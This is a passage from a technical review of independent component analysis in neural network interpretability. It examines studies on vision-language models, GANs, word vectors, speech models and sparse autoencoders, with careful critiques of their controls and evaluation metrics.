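|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36 | 4,096 | 265 on average | about 196,000 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 4,096 | 576 | about 426,000 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 2,560 | 256 | about 189,000 |

Kitano and colleagues ran FastICA separately on each layer, with 740 components in the main analysis. This is far fewer than the number of units, so whitening has to discard most of the dimensions. Standard software keeps those with the most variance. In CLIP's final embedding, however, the heavy-tailed directions mostly had little variance. If the same is true of visual tokens, the fits left out some of the most promising directions. FastICA could run for up to 10,000 iterations, and if it had not converged by then, they used the iteration in which the axes moved least.

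They interpreted each component from the 100 visual tokens with the highest scores, using two rules:

- **Object-selective.** More than half of the 100 tokens belong to the same object category. Each token gets the category that covers most of its region of the photograph, or "background" if none of the 74 is present.
- **Position-selective.** The 100 tokens lie so close together in their respective pictures that the standard deviation of their coordinates is smaller than one token's region.

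In Qwen, one component responds to broccoli and another to zebras, each in several photographs. Others respond to tokens near the upper left or lower right of the picture, whatever is there. Kitano and colleagues also found components whose top tokens come from different kinds of object but share a colour. They did not count these components, and both of their examples respond to black regions, so the components could be responding to darkness rather than colour.

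### How the components change from layer to layer

In all three models, object-selective components are common in the early layers and become rarer towards the middle. They become more common again in the later layers of Gemma and LLaVA, but stay rare in Qwen. Position-selective components gradually become much more common towards the later layers of Qwen, while in Gemma and LLaVA they remain less common and their frequency changes little.

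A model may still represent objects in layers where fewer components are selective for them. Kitano and colleagues suggest that the information may be spread over several directions in the middle layers, so that no single component carries enough of it to pass the test. In Gemma and LLaVA, it may become concentrated again in layers closer to the text output.

The differences between models are harder to explain. Qwen keeps each photograph close to its original shape and encodes position in its own way, which may help it preserve the layout. But the three models also differ in their training data and in how their tokens exchange information, so the comparison does not show which difference is responsible. The position rule may also be stricter for some models than for others. A token covers about 4% of the picture's width in LLaVA, which uses a 24 × 24 grid, and about 6% in Gemma, which uses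 a 16 × 16 grid. If the limit is the width of a token, a component of the same precision could pass the rule in Gemma and fail it in LLaVA. Token size cannot explain why Qwen differs from Gemma, because their tokens are about the same size.

Position components are also not very surprising. A model that processes an image as a list of tokens needs information about where each token belongs, so this information enters the network whatever the image contains. Finding these components is still useful because it lets researchers identify which directions carry position information, and in which layers.

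### As many components as photographs

A more serious concern is that ICA could find a direction that simply identifies one photograph. Kitano and colleagues fitted 740 components to 740 photographs, and the tokens from one photograph have a lot in common, including the lighting, the scene and information that earlier layers have passed between them.

ICA would strongly favor such a direction. If it is on for all the tokens of one photograph and off for the rest, it is on for 1 token in 740, and the formula for on-off features gives an excess kurtosis of about 735. A true zebra direction, on for a fifth of the area of each of ten photographs, would have an excess kurtosis of only about 365.

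A component that has merely memorised one photograph could still satisfy the rule for object-selective components. In Qwen, a zebra that fills a fifth of a photograph accounts for about 53 tokens. Those tokens could fill more than half of the component's top 100, so it could count as a zebra component. The position rule is much safer because only about a dozen tokens from any one photograph can lie close enough together to satisfy it, so the top 100 must come from at least eight photographs.

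Kitano and colleagues repeated the Qwen analysis with 265 components, the average number of tokens per image, and with 74, the number of object categories. The share of selective components changed, but object-selective components were still more common in early layers and position-selective ones in later layers. With 74 components there is one for every ten photographs, so memorised photographs are much less likely to explain the trend. They also ran the 74-component version with five random seeds and got similar curves, although individual components may differ between runs. They did not repeat the 740-component fits with other seeds, and they ran none of these checks on Gemma or LLaVA.

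Kitano and colleagues interpreted the components only on the photographs used to fit them, and they acknowledge that the labels may not hold for other data. Scoring new photographs with the fitted components would test this directly, for example by showing whether the zebra component still picks out zebras. They also did not count how many random directions or PCA directions would pass the same two rules, so it is difficult to say how much of the selectivity is due to ICA. Nor did they test whether changing a component changes the model's description of a picture, so the zebra component may carry information that the model never uses.

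### Changing the picture

Image generators are well suited to that last kind of test, because anyone can move a vector along a direction and look at the new picture. The best-studied are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images from random vectors while a second learns to tell them from real ones. *GANSpace* (2020) introduced a simple way to find useful directions in GANs by running PCA on internal vectors from many generated images. Moving along one of the principal directions can change the pose or the smile in a generated face.

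Neither method is useful on the random vectors, because they usually come from a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction. But StyleGAN, a popular family of GANs, first transforms the random vector into a second vector, from which the generator builds the image. This transformation is learned and nonlinear, so its output can have non-Gaussian directions.

*CLIP2StyleGAN* (2021) includes an early attempt to apply ICA to CLIP instead of the generator. The paper mainly uses PCA on CLIP embeddings of face photographs, but an appendix tries ICA with 10 to 20 components. This gave new directions, which the method automatically labelled "Grandson/kid", "Elder/Grandma" and "Surprised/shocked/excited". To turn a direction into an edit, the method takes photographs from its two ends, finds the StyleGAN vectors that reproduce them, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two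 groups. The edited faces changed as the labels suggested. The edits are direct evidence about the classifier's direction but only indirect evidence about the ICA component, and the appendix gives a few examples and no measurements.

*OptGAN* (Zhang and Schomaker, 2022) applied ICA to the weights of DiverGAN, a generator that produces images from a text description and a random vector. It used the weight matrix of the first layer that the random vector passes through, and required the resulting directions to be perpendicular. For birds, the directions changed rotation, size and background, and for faces they changed pose, hair and smile.

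They compared the method with SeFa, which does nearly the same thing as PCA on the same weights. Both found the same directions for rotation and pose. In a small test with 100 generated faces, people chose the edit that changed the smile or the hair most accurately, and ICA did better than SeFa on both. The test covered only two hand-picked directions, so it is weak evidence about the others. ICA was also applied to weights here, so the result doesn't directly show whether activations have readable components.

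The closest test of ICA on internal vectors is *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* by Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023). They replaced PCA with ICA in GANSpace and tried both on two face generators, StyleGAN2 and a much smaller GAN. In StyleGAN2, ICA produced edits for body weight, brightness and background that PCA did not. They also judged by eye that the edits were better separated with 100 components than with 20.

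They then generated 1,000 faces, applied a random edit to each, and calculated the Fréchet inception distance between the original and edited sets. A lower distance means the two sets are more alike.

| Generator and method | Edit strength up to 3 | Edit strength up to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, PCA | 25.26 | 33.33 |
| StyleGAN2, ICA with 20 components | 25.48 | 35.16 |
| StyleGAN2, ICA with 100 components | 20.13 | 25.43 |
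| Small GAN, PCA | 20.41 | 24.33 |
| Small GAN, ICA with 500 components | 20.44 | 24.13 |
| Small GAN, ICA with 1,000 components | 20.92 | 23.82 |

Palaev and colleagues interpret a lower distance as a better edit. But an edit that changes nothing would have a distance of zero, so the lower figures for 100 components may just mean that those edits were weaker. The distance also does not show whether an edit changes one property or several. The visual examples are therefore more informative than the table, although nobody scored them.

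In the small GAN, ICA also gave a more varied set of edits than PCA, but going from 500 to 1,000 components separated the edits only slightly better. Palaev and colleagues applied ICA to a convolutional layer of 16,384 units, and it converged only at those two settings. They consider ICA much less effective in this GAN than in StyleGAN2, and suggest that the layer has no independent components. StyleGAN2's second vector, by contrast, was already known to keep different properties fairly separate. If they are right, ICA works best where the network already separates properties to a large extent.

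Diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise, have largely replaced GANs, but there seems to be no comparable study of ICA for them. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) used PCA on activations from the middle of the denoising network and found directions for pose, smile, gender and age. Random directions of the same length made only minor changes to the image, and larger steps along them quickly ruined it. Running ICA on the same activations and comparing its edits with those of PCA would take fairly little compute.

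## Do the same components return in another run, another network or another modality?

FastICA starts from random axes, so two runs on the same activations can return different components. If a zebra component appears with one random seed but not the next, it reflects the fit and provides very little evidence about the network. A component that appears in every run may still be specific to one training of the network, in which case somebody would have to label the components again after each retraining.

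Researchers have tested whether the same components return by refitting ICA on the same data, comparing networks trained separately on the same task, and comparing different kinds of networks, including image networks with word vectors. Because the order and sign of the components are arbitrary, every test has to match them first, usually by correlating their scores on the same inputs.

### Refitting ICA on the same data

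After whitening, the correlation between the scores of two components equals the cosine of the angle between their axes. A correlation of 0.8 therefore means the axes are 37 degrees apart, which is a looser match than it sounds. It is still much stronger than chance, since two random axes in 300 dimensions typically have an absolute correlation of about 0.05.

Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, tested how well components survive a refit. They used fastText word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of 300 numbers, for 50,000 words each in English, Japanese and Chinese. For each language they ran ICA ten times and grouped the resulting 3,000 components with Icasso, a procedure from brain imaging. Icasso starts with every component in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters, here until 300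 were left. Each cluster then gets a quality index:

average similarity within the cluster − average similarity to all components outside it

where similarity is the correlation without its sign. If all ten runs find the same axis, the index is close to one. (By this formula a cluster with a single member also scores close to one, so the index needs to be read together with the cluster's size.)

The index dropped sharply below 0.8, so Li and colleagues counted the clusters above that value. The table's last column shows the median excess kurtosis Yamagiwa and colleagues found for ICA components of the same kind of word vectors.

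| Language | Clusters above 0.8, out of 300 | Median excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| English | 118 | 30.1 |
| Japanese | 64 | 21.3 |
| Chinese | 104 | 11.8 |

Even in English, well under half of the clusters passed, although the data were identical in every run. Heavy tails do not guarantee stability, since the Japanese components were more heavy-tailed than the Chinese ones but fewer of them reappeared reliably across runs. A scale shared by all directions, like the one in CLIP, could produce this pattern, because it gives every axis heavy tails without favouring any. FastICA may also have stopped at different local optima. A single run would have returned 300 components without showing which ones were reliable.

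Li and colleagues also applied ICA to BERT, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence around it. ICA did not converge, which they attributed mainly to having too little text.

There seems to be no comparable test of individual components in a vision model. The seed checks in *Beyond the Vocabulary* compared only the number of selective components.

### Spikes from too little data

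Components that return in every run can still be meaningless. In *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*, Särelä and Vigário (2003) warned that with too few samples or a lot of noise, ICA produces spike-like signals, near zero almost everywhere and very large at one point.

It is easy to see why this happens. The squared length of a whitened activation averages d, the number of dimensions. If an axis points straight at one typical activation, that activation gets a score of √d, and its fourth power adds d²/n to the average over n activations. If the other scores are roughly normal, the excess kurtosis along this axis is about

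d²/n + 3(1 − d/n)² − 3

The table gives the result for a layer with 768 units and no structure at all.

| Activations | Excess kurtosis along an axis aimed at one of them |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 587 |
| 10,000 | 59 |
| 100,000 | 5.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.6 |

With 1,000 activations, a meaningless axis reaches an excess kurtosis nearly twice the 298 of Liu and Han's component for the word "after". Log cosh offers limited protection here. It gives little weight to a single extreme score, but one activation now accounts for 77% of the variance along the axis and pushes all the other scores towards zero. The average of log cosh falls to about 0.13, far from the 0.375 of a normal distribution, and the algorithm treats this as strong non-normality.

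Using fewer components helps because d is squared in the formula. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) fitted ICA to text embeddings from datasets of 80 to 5,000 text pairs in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*. The results were clearest with 32 or 64 components. Large numbers of components gave no clear signal or failed to converge, which Myntti and colleagues attributed to small and rather uniform datasets. With 32 components, the single-point effect is only about 0.1 for 5,000 pairs (10,000 vectors), but still about 5 for 80 pairs.

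The number of activations can be misleading if the activations resemble each other. Särelä and Vigário describe a worse problem in signals with a 1/f spectrum, where slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. The false components in these signals look like smooth bumps instead of spikes, and Särelä and Vigário argue that the strict ICA model offers no solution. Neighbouring patches of a photograph are also far from independent, so a million patches from a thousand photographs may provide much less information than a million independent samples.

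Changing the seed will not necessarily expose such components, because the same extreme points are in the data every time. Two other checks are better suited to this:

- **Held-out data.** Fit ICA on half of the photographs, keep the mean, the whitening matrix and the rotation fixed, and score the other half. A component that merely points at one activation loses nearly all its kurtosis, while one that responds to zebras should keep it as long as the second half contains some zebras. The split has to be by photograph, since patches from one photograph would otherwise end up on both sides.
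- **Gaussian surrogates.** Replace the activations with the same number of random normal vectors and run ICA with the same settings. The highest excess kurtosis it finds shows what the search can produce from nothing. Matching the covariance of the real data is unnecessary because ICA whitens them anyway. Matching the lengths of the whitened vectors gives a stricter test, as with Ahnouch and Elaachak's spherical clone.

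Yamagiwa and colleagues relied on a simpler argument. Earlier work on projection pursuit suggests that false structure is mainly a danger when the ratio of dimensions to data points is large, and theirs was only 0.006 (300 dimensions and 50,000 words per language). The formula supports this for a typical word, which could produce an excess kurtosis of only about 1.8, compared with medians of 12 to 30 in their seven languages. But a word whose whitened vector is twice as long as usual could produce about 29. Their other argument is more convincing. Many of the same axes appeared in languages whose vectors came from separate texts, and an accident in one set of vectors is unlikely to recur in another.

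### Retraining the network

According to the identifiability theorems, two networks trained in the same way may agree up to a rotation or a linear map, which ICA might then remove. Nelson and colleagues measured how much of this mismatch ICA removes in practice. They took pairs of trained networks, gave both the same inputs and tried four ways of mapping one network's activations onto the other's:

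- **Reordering.** Match the original units one to one, allowing sign flips.
- **ICA.** Run FastICA with all components, then match the components one to one.
- **Best rotation.** Use the paired activations to find the rotation or reflection that fits best, with one overall change of scale.
- **Best linear map.** Do the same with any linear map, found by least squares.

The last two methods are given the paired activations and can fit the whole transformation to them, whereas ICA uses the pairs only to order its components. The error is the average distance between paired activations after mapping, divided by the largest distance between any two activations.

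Nelson and colleagues call the share of the gap between reordering and the best rotation that ICA closes its efficiency:

efficiency = (reordering error − ICA error) / (reordering error − rotation error)

An efficiency of 0% means the ICA components match no better than the original units, and 100% means ICA does as well as the best rotation.

| Pair of networks | Reordering | ICA | Best rotation | Best linear map | Efficiency |
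|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, two training runs | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 25% |
| Masked autoencoder, timm and original versions | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 59% |
| CheXpert masked autoencoder, small and base | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 38% |
| ResNet-18, two training runs | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 40% |

Pythia-160M is a small language model, timm is a library of image models, and CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays. The activations for Pythia and ResNet-18 came from the layer before the output. For the masked autoencoders, Nelson and colleagues averaged the activations over all patches of an image. Only the CheXpert pair compares two model sizes.

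ICA brought the networks closer together in all four pairs, and it did better on the image models than on the language model. But one pair of each kind is weak evidence about images and text in general.

The efficiencies also make the agreement look better than it is. ICA reduced the reordering error itself by 8% for Pythia, 18% for ResNet-18, 20% for the X-ray models and 26% for the other masked autoencoders. The best rotation is also a lenient target, because whitening should undo any stretching as well, so ICA could in principle match the best linear map. Measured against that map, ICA closed between 19% and 34% of the gap. For the masked autoencoders in the second row, the best linear map has a third of the error of the best rotation, so stretching accounts for most of the difference that remains between the two networks after a rotation. ICA left much of the mismatch in place.

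Nelson and colleagues fitted and evaluated each mapping on the same activations, which came from the networks' training data. This probably overstates how well the linear map fits more than it does for the other mappings, because the linear map has the most freedom to adapt to the sample. They also didn't compare ICA with PCA or with randomly rotated axes, so some of ICA's gain may come from whitening and matching alone.

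For interpretability, the main limitation of an average distance is that it doesn't show how well each component returns. An efficiency of 40% could mean that some components return almost exactly while the rest are arbitrary, or that every component returns only approximately. In the first case, a researcher could keep the reliable components and transfer their labels to the new network, but in the second, no label would be safe to transfer. Reporting the correlation between each component and its match would distinguish the two cases.

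Even that list would need careful reading. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) showed that the standard scores for comparing learned representations with known factors, including the average correlation after matching, measure recovery properly only when both the data and the network meet particular conditions.

### Other image networks, and words

Agreement between quite different networks would be stronger evidence that the components reflect something in the images. Yamagiwa and colleagues matched the components of four of their five image networks to those of the fifth, the CLIP vision transformer. For each of the four, they correlated every component with every CLIP component across the ImageNet photographs. They paired the two components with the highest correlation, removed both, and repeated this until one network had no components left.

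Three of the other networks have fewer components than CLIP, so some CLIP components were left without a partner. With ICA, 276 of CLIP's 768 components had a partner in all four other networks, compared with about 123 expected if partners were assigned at random. With PCA, 292 did, so the count is not evidence in favour of ICA. The procedure pairs components even when their correlation is weak, so the number of pairs is much less informative than the strength of the correlations.

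ICA does give stronger matches than PCA. Yamagiwa and colleagues plotted the correlations between CLIP and ResMLP-12 for 100 matched components. The ICA plot has a clear diagonal line, which means that each component correlates strongly with its partner and hardly at all with the others. The line is much fainter with PCA. They give no average correlations for the image networks, so it is hard to say how close the typical match is.

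They then matched the CLIP components with those of English fastText vectors through the names of the ImageNet classes. They split each name into words and paired every photograph in the class with each word, so a photograph of a king snake went with both "king" and "snake". They corrected for how often each word occurred, calculated the correlations and matched the components as before. One CLIP component responds to beer and bottles. The matching fastText component has high scores for "beer", "bottle" and "wine", and the matching components in three of the other image networks also respond to alcoholic drinks.

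Yamagiwa and colleagues sorted the pairs by their correlation with fastText, so the first 100 in the published plots are the ones that correlate best. For each class in the plots, they also showed the word from its name that scored highest on the matched component (for example, "snake" rather than "king"), which makes the agreement look cleaner than it would with every word included.

They point out that ResMLP-12 and Swin-S also line up with fastText, so the agreement cannot be due only to CLIP having learned from captions. Human categories could still explain much of it. The four networks other than CLIP are ImageNet classifiers, trained to separate the same classes that were used to link images to words, and that alone should make their last layers agree to some extent. Using an encoder trained without labels or captions, such as DINOv2, would be a better test of whether the photographs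 themselves determine the components.

Some components may exist in one network but not in another. Myntti and colleagues fitted 32 components to English sentences and their French translations, then measured how much each component's score differed between a sentence and its translation. In multilingual-e5-large-instruct, a text-embedding model, the difference was concentrated in one component, which apparently represents the language. EmbeddingGemma, a similar model from Google, had no such component. EmbeddingGemma may still have a direction for language, because the reduction to 32 dimensions before the rotation could have removed that direction.

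### How much do languages share?

Word vectors allow a more exact test, because translations identify matching inputs. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured how often the correct translation of an English word ranked first, averaged over five languages. They compared ICA and PCA with two methods that use known translations to fit a full linear map or rotation. They also repeated the test after applying a different random rotation and rescaling to each language's vectors.

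| Method | Original vectors | After random distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map fitted to translations | 84.7% | 55.3% |
| Rotation fitted to translations | 85.0% | 18.7% |
| ICA | 19.5% | 18.6% |
| PCA | 0.9% | 0.6% |

ICA is about twenty times as accurate as PCA, and the distortion hardly changes its accuracy, as expected if whitening removes the stretching and ICA then finds the same axes. But the fitted rotation reaches 85% on the original vectors, so the languages share much more structure than ICA recovers. On another set of vectors already aligned across languages, ICA reaches 43%.

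Yamagiwa and colleagues describe the axes as nearly universal across languages. Li and colleagues applied a stricter test to English, Japanese and Chinese and found fewer matches. They took the 118 best clusters from each language and kept the central component of each, including 54 Japanese and 14 Chinese components from clusters that had not passed the 0.8 threshold. They then tested whether components from different languages were statistically independent across translated words, corrected for multiple comparisons, and grouped those that were not independent.

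Of the 354 components, 120 had a match in at least one other language. They formed 47 groups, 26 of which covered all three languages. One group links the English words "war", "army" and "navy" with Japanese words for trench, division and infantry and Chinese words for cavalry and infantry. Another links boats in English with fishing and whaling in the other two languages.

Roughly a third of the candidates therefore had a counterpart, but the match did not have to be close. With thousands of words, a correlation of 0.15 was enough to be significant, although two components with that correlation share only about 2% of their variance. Many of the correlations may be much higher.

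Five people who knew all three languages also judged whether the matched components had the same meaning. Li and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.364 and conclude that the matches agree fairly well with human judgement. However, kappa measures how much the judges agreed with each other, not how many matches they accepted. The published figures imply that the judges gave one answer about 62% of the time and the other about 38%, but don't show which answer was "yes".

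Hyvärinen and Ramkumar designed the significance test for brain imaging, to find components that several people share. It needs only the responses of two systems to the same inputs, so it could also match the components of an image network with those of a person's brain responses to the same photographs. A PCA baseline would show whether ICA's axes are more widely shared than PCA's.

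## How much comes from whitening, and how much from the ICA rotation?

ICA whitens the activations and then rotates them, so a gain credited to ICA may come from the whitening alone. Most studies so far compare ICA components with a network's raw units or with random directions in the original space, which differ from ICA in both steps. Whitening takes one matrix decomposition and no search. If it accounts for most of the gain, there is little reason to run FastICA, and even less to think that the particular axes FastICA finds are meaningful.

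A fair control is to whiten the activations and then apply a random rotation, which keeps the effects of whitening but not ICA's choice of axes. Whitened activations on their principal axes are a less neutral baseline, because those axes are already a particular choice of rotation. But they are useful for testing whether choosing axes by non-Gaussianity works better than choosing them by variance, which is a narrower question.

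The test also has to be one that a rotation can affect, and many common tests are not.

| Test | Can whitening change the result? | Can a rotation change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on all coordinates, with no penalty on its weights | No | No |
| Distances or angles between centred activations | Yes | No |
| Decision trees, sparse probes, labels for single components | Yes | Yes |

In the odd-word test on word vectors, ICA scored 1.57 and PCA 1.13. Yamagiwa and colleagues had whitened the vectors for both methods, so the two sets of axes differ only by a rotation. They also tried symmetric whitening, which rotates the whitened data back to their original orientation. It scored only 1.04, where 1 means that the odd word is no further from the top words than they are from each other, so whitening alone did almost nothing for readability.

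In a second test, they kept only the few largest components of each word's whitened vector, set the rest to zero, and used the result to solve analogies and judge how similar words are. A rotation can't affect these tasks when all 300 components are kept. With fewer, ICA performed best on average, so a few of its components capture more of a word's meaning.

### Edited cells on unseen plates

Nelson and colleagues ran the full control on a vision model, OpenPhenom, which is a masked autoencoder for microscopy images of stained cells. In the images they used, some cells had a single gene disrupted with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and others served as controls. The task was to tell the two groups apart.

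What makes this difficult is that the cells sit on plates, and pictures from different plates, laboratories or microscopes differ for reasons that have nothing to do with biology. A classifier that relies on such batch effects will do badly on a new plate. Nelson and colleagues therefore tested only on plates that the classifier had not seen. (Their main text describes training on 80% of the plates and testing on the rest, while an appendix describes training on one plate and testing on all the others.)

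They fitted the whitening and the ICA rotation to one patch from each of about 222,000 images and kept all the principal directions. The classifier was a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. The table gives its AUROC, which is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen edited picture above a randomly chosen control. Guessing gives 0.5. The last row is a plain average over the six genes.

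| Gene | Raw embedding | Whitened, random rotation | Whitened, principal axes | Whitened, ICA rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYP11B1 | 0.663 | 0.678 | 0.692 | 0.709 |
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.749 |
| HCK | 0.670 | 0.668 | 0.693 | 0.711 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.705 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.792 | 0.811 | 0.815 |
| SRC | 0.660 | 0.676 | 0.694 | 0.706 |
| Average | 0.690 | 0.703 | 0.717 | 0.733 |

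ICA scores highest for every gene, but the gains are small. It beats the raw embedding by 0.042 on average. Whitening with a random rotation adds 0.013, so about a third of the gain doesn't depend on choosing particular axes. Switching to the principal axes, which PCA provides, adds another 0.014. Moving from those to the ICA axes adds the remaining 0.015, which means the classifier ranks about three more pairs correctly out of every 200.

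ICA's advantage over a random rotation is fairly secure, at more than two and a half times the combined standard error for each gene. Its advantage over the principal axes is less secure. It exceeds two combined standard errors for EIF3H, MTOR and (barely) HCK, but not for the other three genes, and for PLK1 it is only 0.004. These standard errors cover variation between test folds, but not between different random rotations or ICA seeds.

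The classifier makes the two contributions harder to separate. A decision tree compares one coordinate at a time with a threshold, so rescaling a coordinate doesn't change the splits available to it. The improvement from the raw embedding to the principal axes must therefore come from the new axes, not from equalising the variances. Equal variances matter only once a further rotation mixes the coordinates, as the random and ICA rotations do. Some of the raw embedding's own axes may also be useful, so the first 0.013 is the net effect of whitening and losing those axes.

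Nelson and colleagues also looked at which coordinates the trees used. Their sparsity score is

(√D − 1/‖c‖) / (√D − 1)

where D is the number of coordinates, c lists the share of all splits that use each one, and ‖c‖ is the length of that list as a vector. It is 0 if the trees use every coordinate equally often and 1 if they use only one. Their concentration score compares a classifier that has only the most important coordinates with one that has only the rest. A score of 0.386 means that the first has an AUROC 38.6% higher than the second.

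| | Raw embedding | Random rotation | Principal axes | ICA rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity, average over genes | 0.187 | 0.200 | 0.226 | 0.254 |
| Concentration, top 25% against the rest | 0.163 | 0.287 | 0.332 | 0.386 |
| Concentration, top 50% against the rest | 0.133 | 0.235 | 0.314 | 0.334 |

Even at these sparsity scores, the signal is spread over many components. If the trees used a fraction q of the coordinates equally and ignored the rest, the score would be about 1 − √q in a large embedding. A score of 0.254 therefore corresponds to using about 56% of the coordinates, and 0.200 to about 64%.

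More than half of the rise in concentration already appears with the random rotation. Nelson and colleagues suggest that whitening alone may push a representation towards meaningful axes. That could explain the result for the principal axes, but a random rotation destroys any alignment with those axes, so something else must be raising the score for the random rotation.

The paper interprets the experiment as separating biology from batch effects. Better results on unseen plates are consistent with this interpretation, but the paper does not report how well the same components predict the plate. If the separation is real, the components that matter most for detecting an edited gene should predict the plate poorly, which would be easy to check.

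### Speech units, where a rotation changes nothing

*Discrete Speech Unit Extraction via Independent Component Analysis* (Nakamura, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared whitening and ICA on speech models. These models learn from unlabelled recordings and produce one activation for each short slice of sound. Engineers often compress speech by grouping the activations into clusters with k-means and replacing each slice with its cluster number. A second network then transcribes the speech from these numbers.

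Their main model was XLS-R-300M, trained on recordings in many languages. They took activations from its 17th layer, prepared them in different ways and grouped them into 2,000 clusters. The table shows the percentage of characters the transcriber got wrong when k-means grouped activations by the angle between them. The last column gives the size of the code.

| Preparation | English, clear | English, harder | 143 languages | Bits per second |
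|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 9.2 | 22.7 | 398 |
| Each unit scaled to variance one | 2.6 | 7.5 | 20.9 | 411 |
| PCA without whitening | 3.4 | 9.3 | 22.8 | 401 |
| Whitening | 2.5 | 7.2 | 21.3 | 373 |
| Whitening and ICA | 2.5 | 7.1 | 20.9 | 372 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from rescaling. Scaling each unit separately gives most of it, and whitening also shortens the code. ICA lowers the error rate by at most 0.4 percentage points compared with whitening alone.

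Even this small difference says nothing about the ICA rotation. K-means depends only on distances or angles, which a rotation leaves alone, so an exact rotation could not have changed the clusters except through chance in the clustering. Nakamura and colleagues used a version of ICA that is free to stretch the whitened data as well. It looks for the matrix that makes the scores most likely under a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails. For a direction with variance one and a fixed orientation, the best stretch is

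1 / mean|y|

where y is the score along that direction. A normally distributed score has a mean absolute value of about 0.80, which gives a stretch of 1.25. A feature that is on for 1% of inputs has a mean absolute value of about 0.20, which gives a stretch of 5. Heavy-tailed components therefore end up larger and count for more in the clustering. This may be what helped slightly, but it is a different mechanism from finding the right axes.

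The lengths of the whitened activations interfered with clustering. When k-means used ordinary distances instead of angles, whitening raised the error on the 143 languages from 22.9% to 27.1%. In CLIP and DINOv2, the whitened length mostly reflects how unusual an image is. If the same holds for speech, ordinary distances would group sounds partly by how unusual they are, which would help little with transcription.

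The benefit also depends on the model. With wav2vec 2.0, an English model trained in the same way as XLS-R, ICA with angles cut the error on harder English from 6.1% to 3.9% but raised it from 27.2% to 30.4% on the multilingual test. It made every result worse for mHuBERT and WavLM, two models trained with a different method. For example, the error on harder English rose from 12.5% to 13.5% for mHuBERT and from 3.3% to 3.8% for WavLM. These three models were not tested with whitening alone, so the harm may well come from whitening.

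The rotation does matter for what single components respond to. Nakamura and colleagues averaged WavLM's last-layer activations over each of 187,737 speech sounds from 630 speakers and fitted 100 components. They inspected the five sounds at each end of a component. One component has "b" sounds at one end and "p" sounds at the other, and a second does the same for "z" and "s". The sounds in each pair differ mainly in whether the vocal cords vibrate. Another component contrasts "f" with the "th" of "thin".

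These examples are appealing because linguists describe consonants by the same contrasts. But Nakamura and colleagues showed only components whose five sounds at each end all matched. They did not say how many of the 100 components met that standard, and they did not inspect principal axes or a random rotation in the same way.

### Whitening before training a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders make it possible to study whitening separately from the ICA rotation. An autoencoder learns its own directions, so in principle it can find the same ones however its input is rotated. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) trained autoencoders on activations from two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with and without whitening them first.

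They used ReLU autoencoders, which are trained with a penalty that grows with the total activity of their features, and Top-K autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features active, here 80 or 160. The scores come from SAEBench, the benchmark suite that Liu and Han also used, and cover sparse probing, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal. The last test starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two properties, such as profession and gender, and checks whether deleting a few features removes the confusion.

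| Score | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | Top-K | Top-K, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 20 features | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 20 features | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Language model's predictions preserved | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |

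Whitening raised sparse probing scores by about 0.055 for both ReLU and Top-K autoencoders. It also made reconstruction slightly worse for both, reducing the variance explained by about four percentage points. Scores on the other two tests improved only for ReLU autoencoders. The changes for Top-K were too small to distinguish from chance.

The largest gain, 372% on targeted probe perturbation, is the least informative. It starts from a score close to zero, and the whitened ReLU autoencoders still did worse than Top-K autoencoders without whitening. Chanin's audit also recommends avoiding this metric. Sarawatula and Klindt gave the whitened and ordinary ReLU autoencoders the same penalty, but whitening changes the scale of the input, so the number of active features may differ between them. Their result tables do not show these numbers. The whitened and ordinary Top-K autoencoders did have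 the same number of active features, and only sparse probing improved there, so it is the most convincing of the gains.

Their explanation is that whitening makes the sparse directions match the correct ones. They mixed two sparse sources and tried every pair of directions on a grid of 1,024 angles each. The pair with the smallest average scores was the true pair only after whitening. If one direction has a standard deviation of 10 and another of 1, scores along the second are small whatever their distribution, so a penalty on total activity favours it. Once every direction has variance one, average scores can be small only if the distribution has a sharp peak and heavy tails, so the penalty favours much the same distributions as ICA does.

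They explain the loss in reconstruction by saying that whitening gives all directions equal importance, including those that contain mostly noise, so the autoencoder may spend some of its limited capacity on noise. This can be only part of the explanation, because they undo the whitening before measuring the reconstruction error, and mistakes along strong directions therefore still add more to the training loss. Whitening equalises only the input to the autoencoder and the scale on which the penalty acts.

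These results concern language models, and Sarawatula and Klindt leave vision and audio to future work. But the results affect how to read Liu and Han's benchmarks, because whitening alone can raise an autoencoder's score on both tests where ICA did well against public autoencoders. Liu and Han's comparison includes neither a whitened autoencoder nor whitening followed by a random rotation, so it is unclear how much of ICA's performance comes from its axes.

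### Weak directions become as large as strong ones

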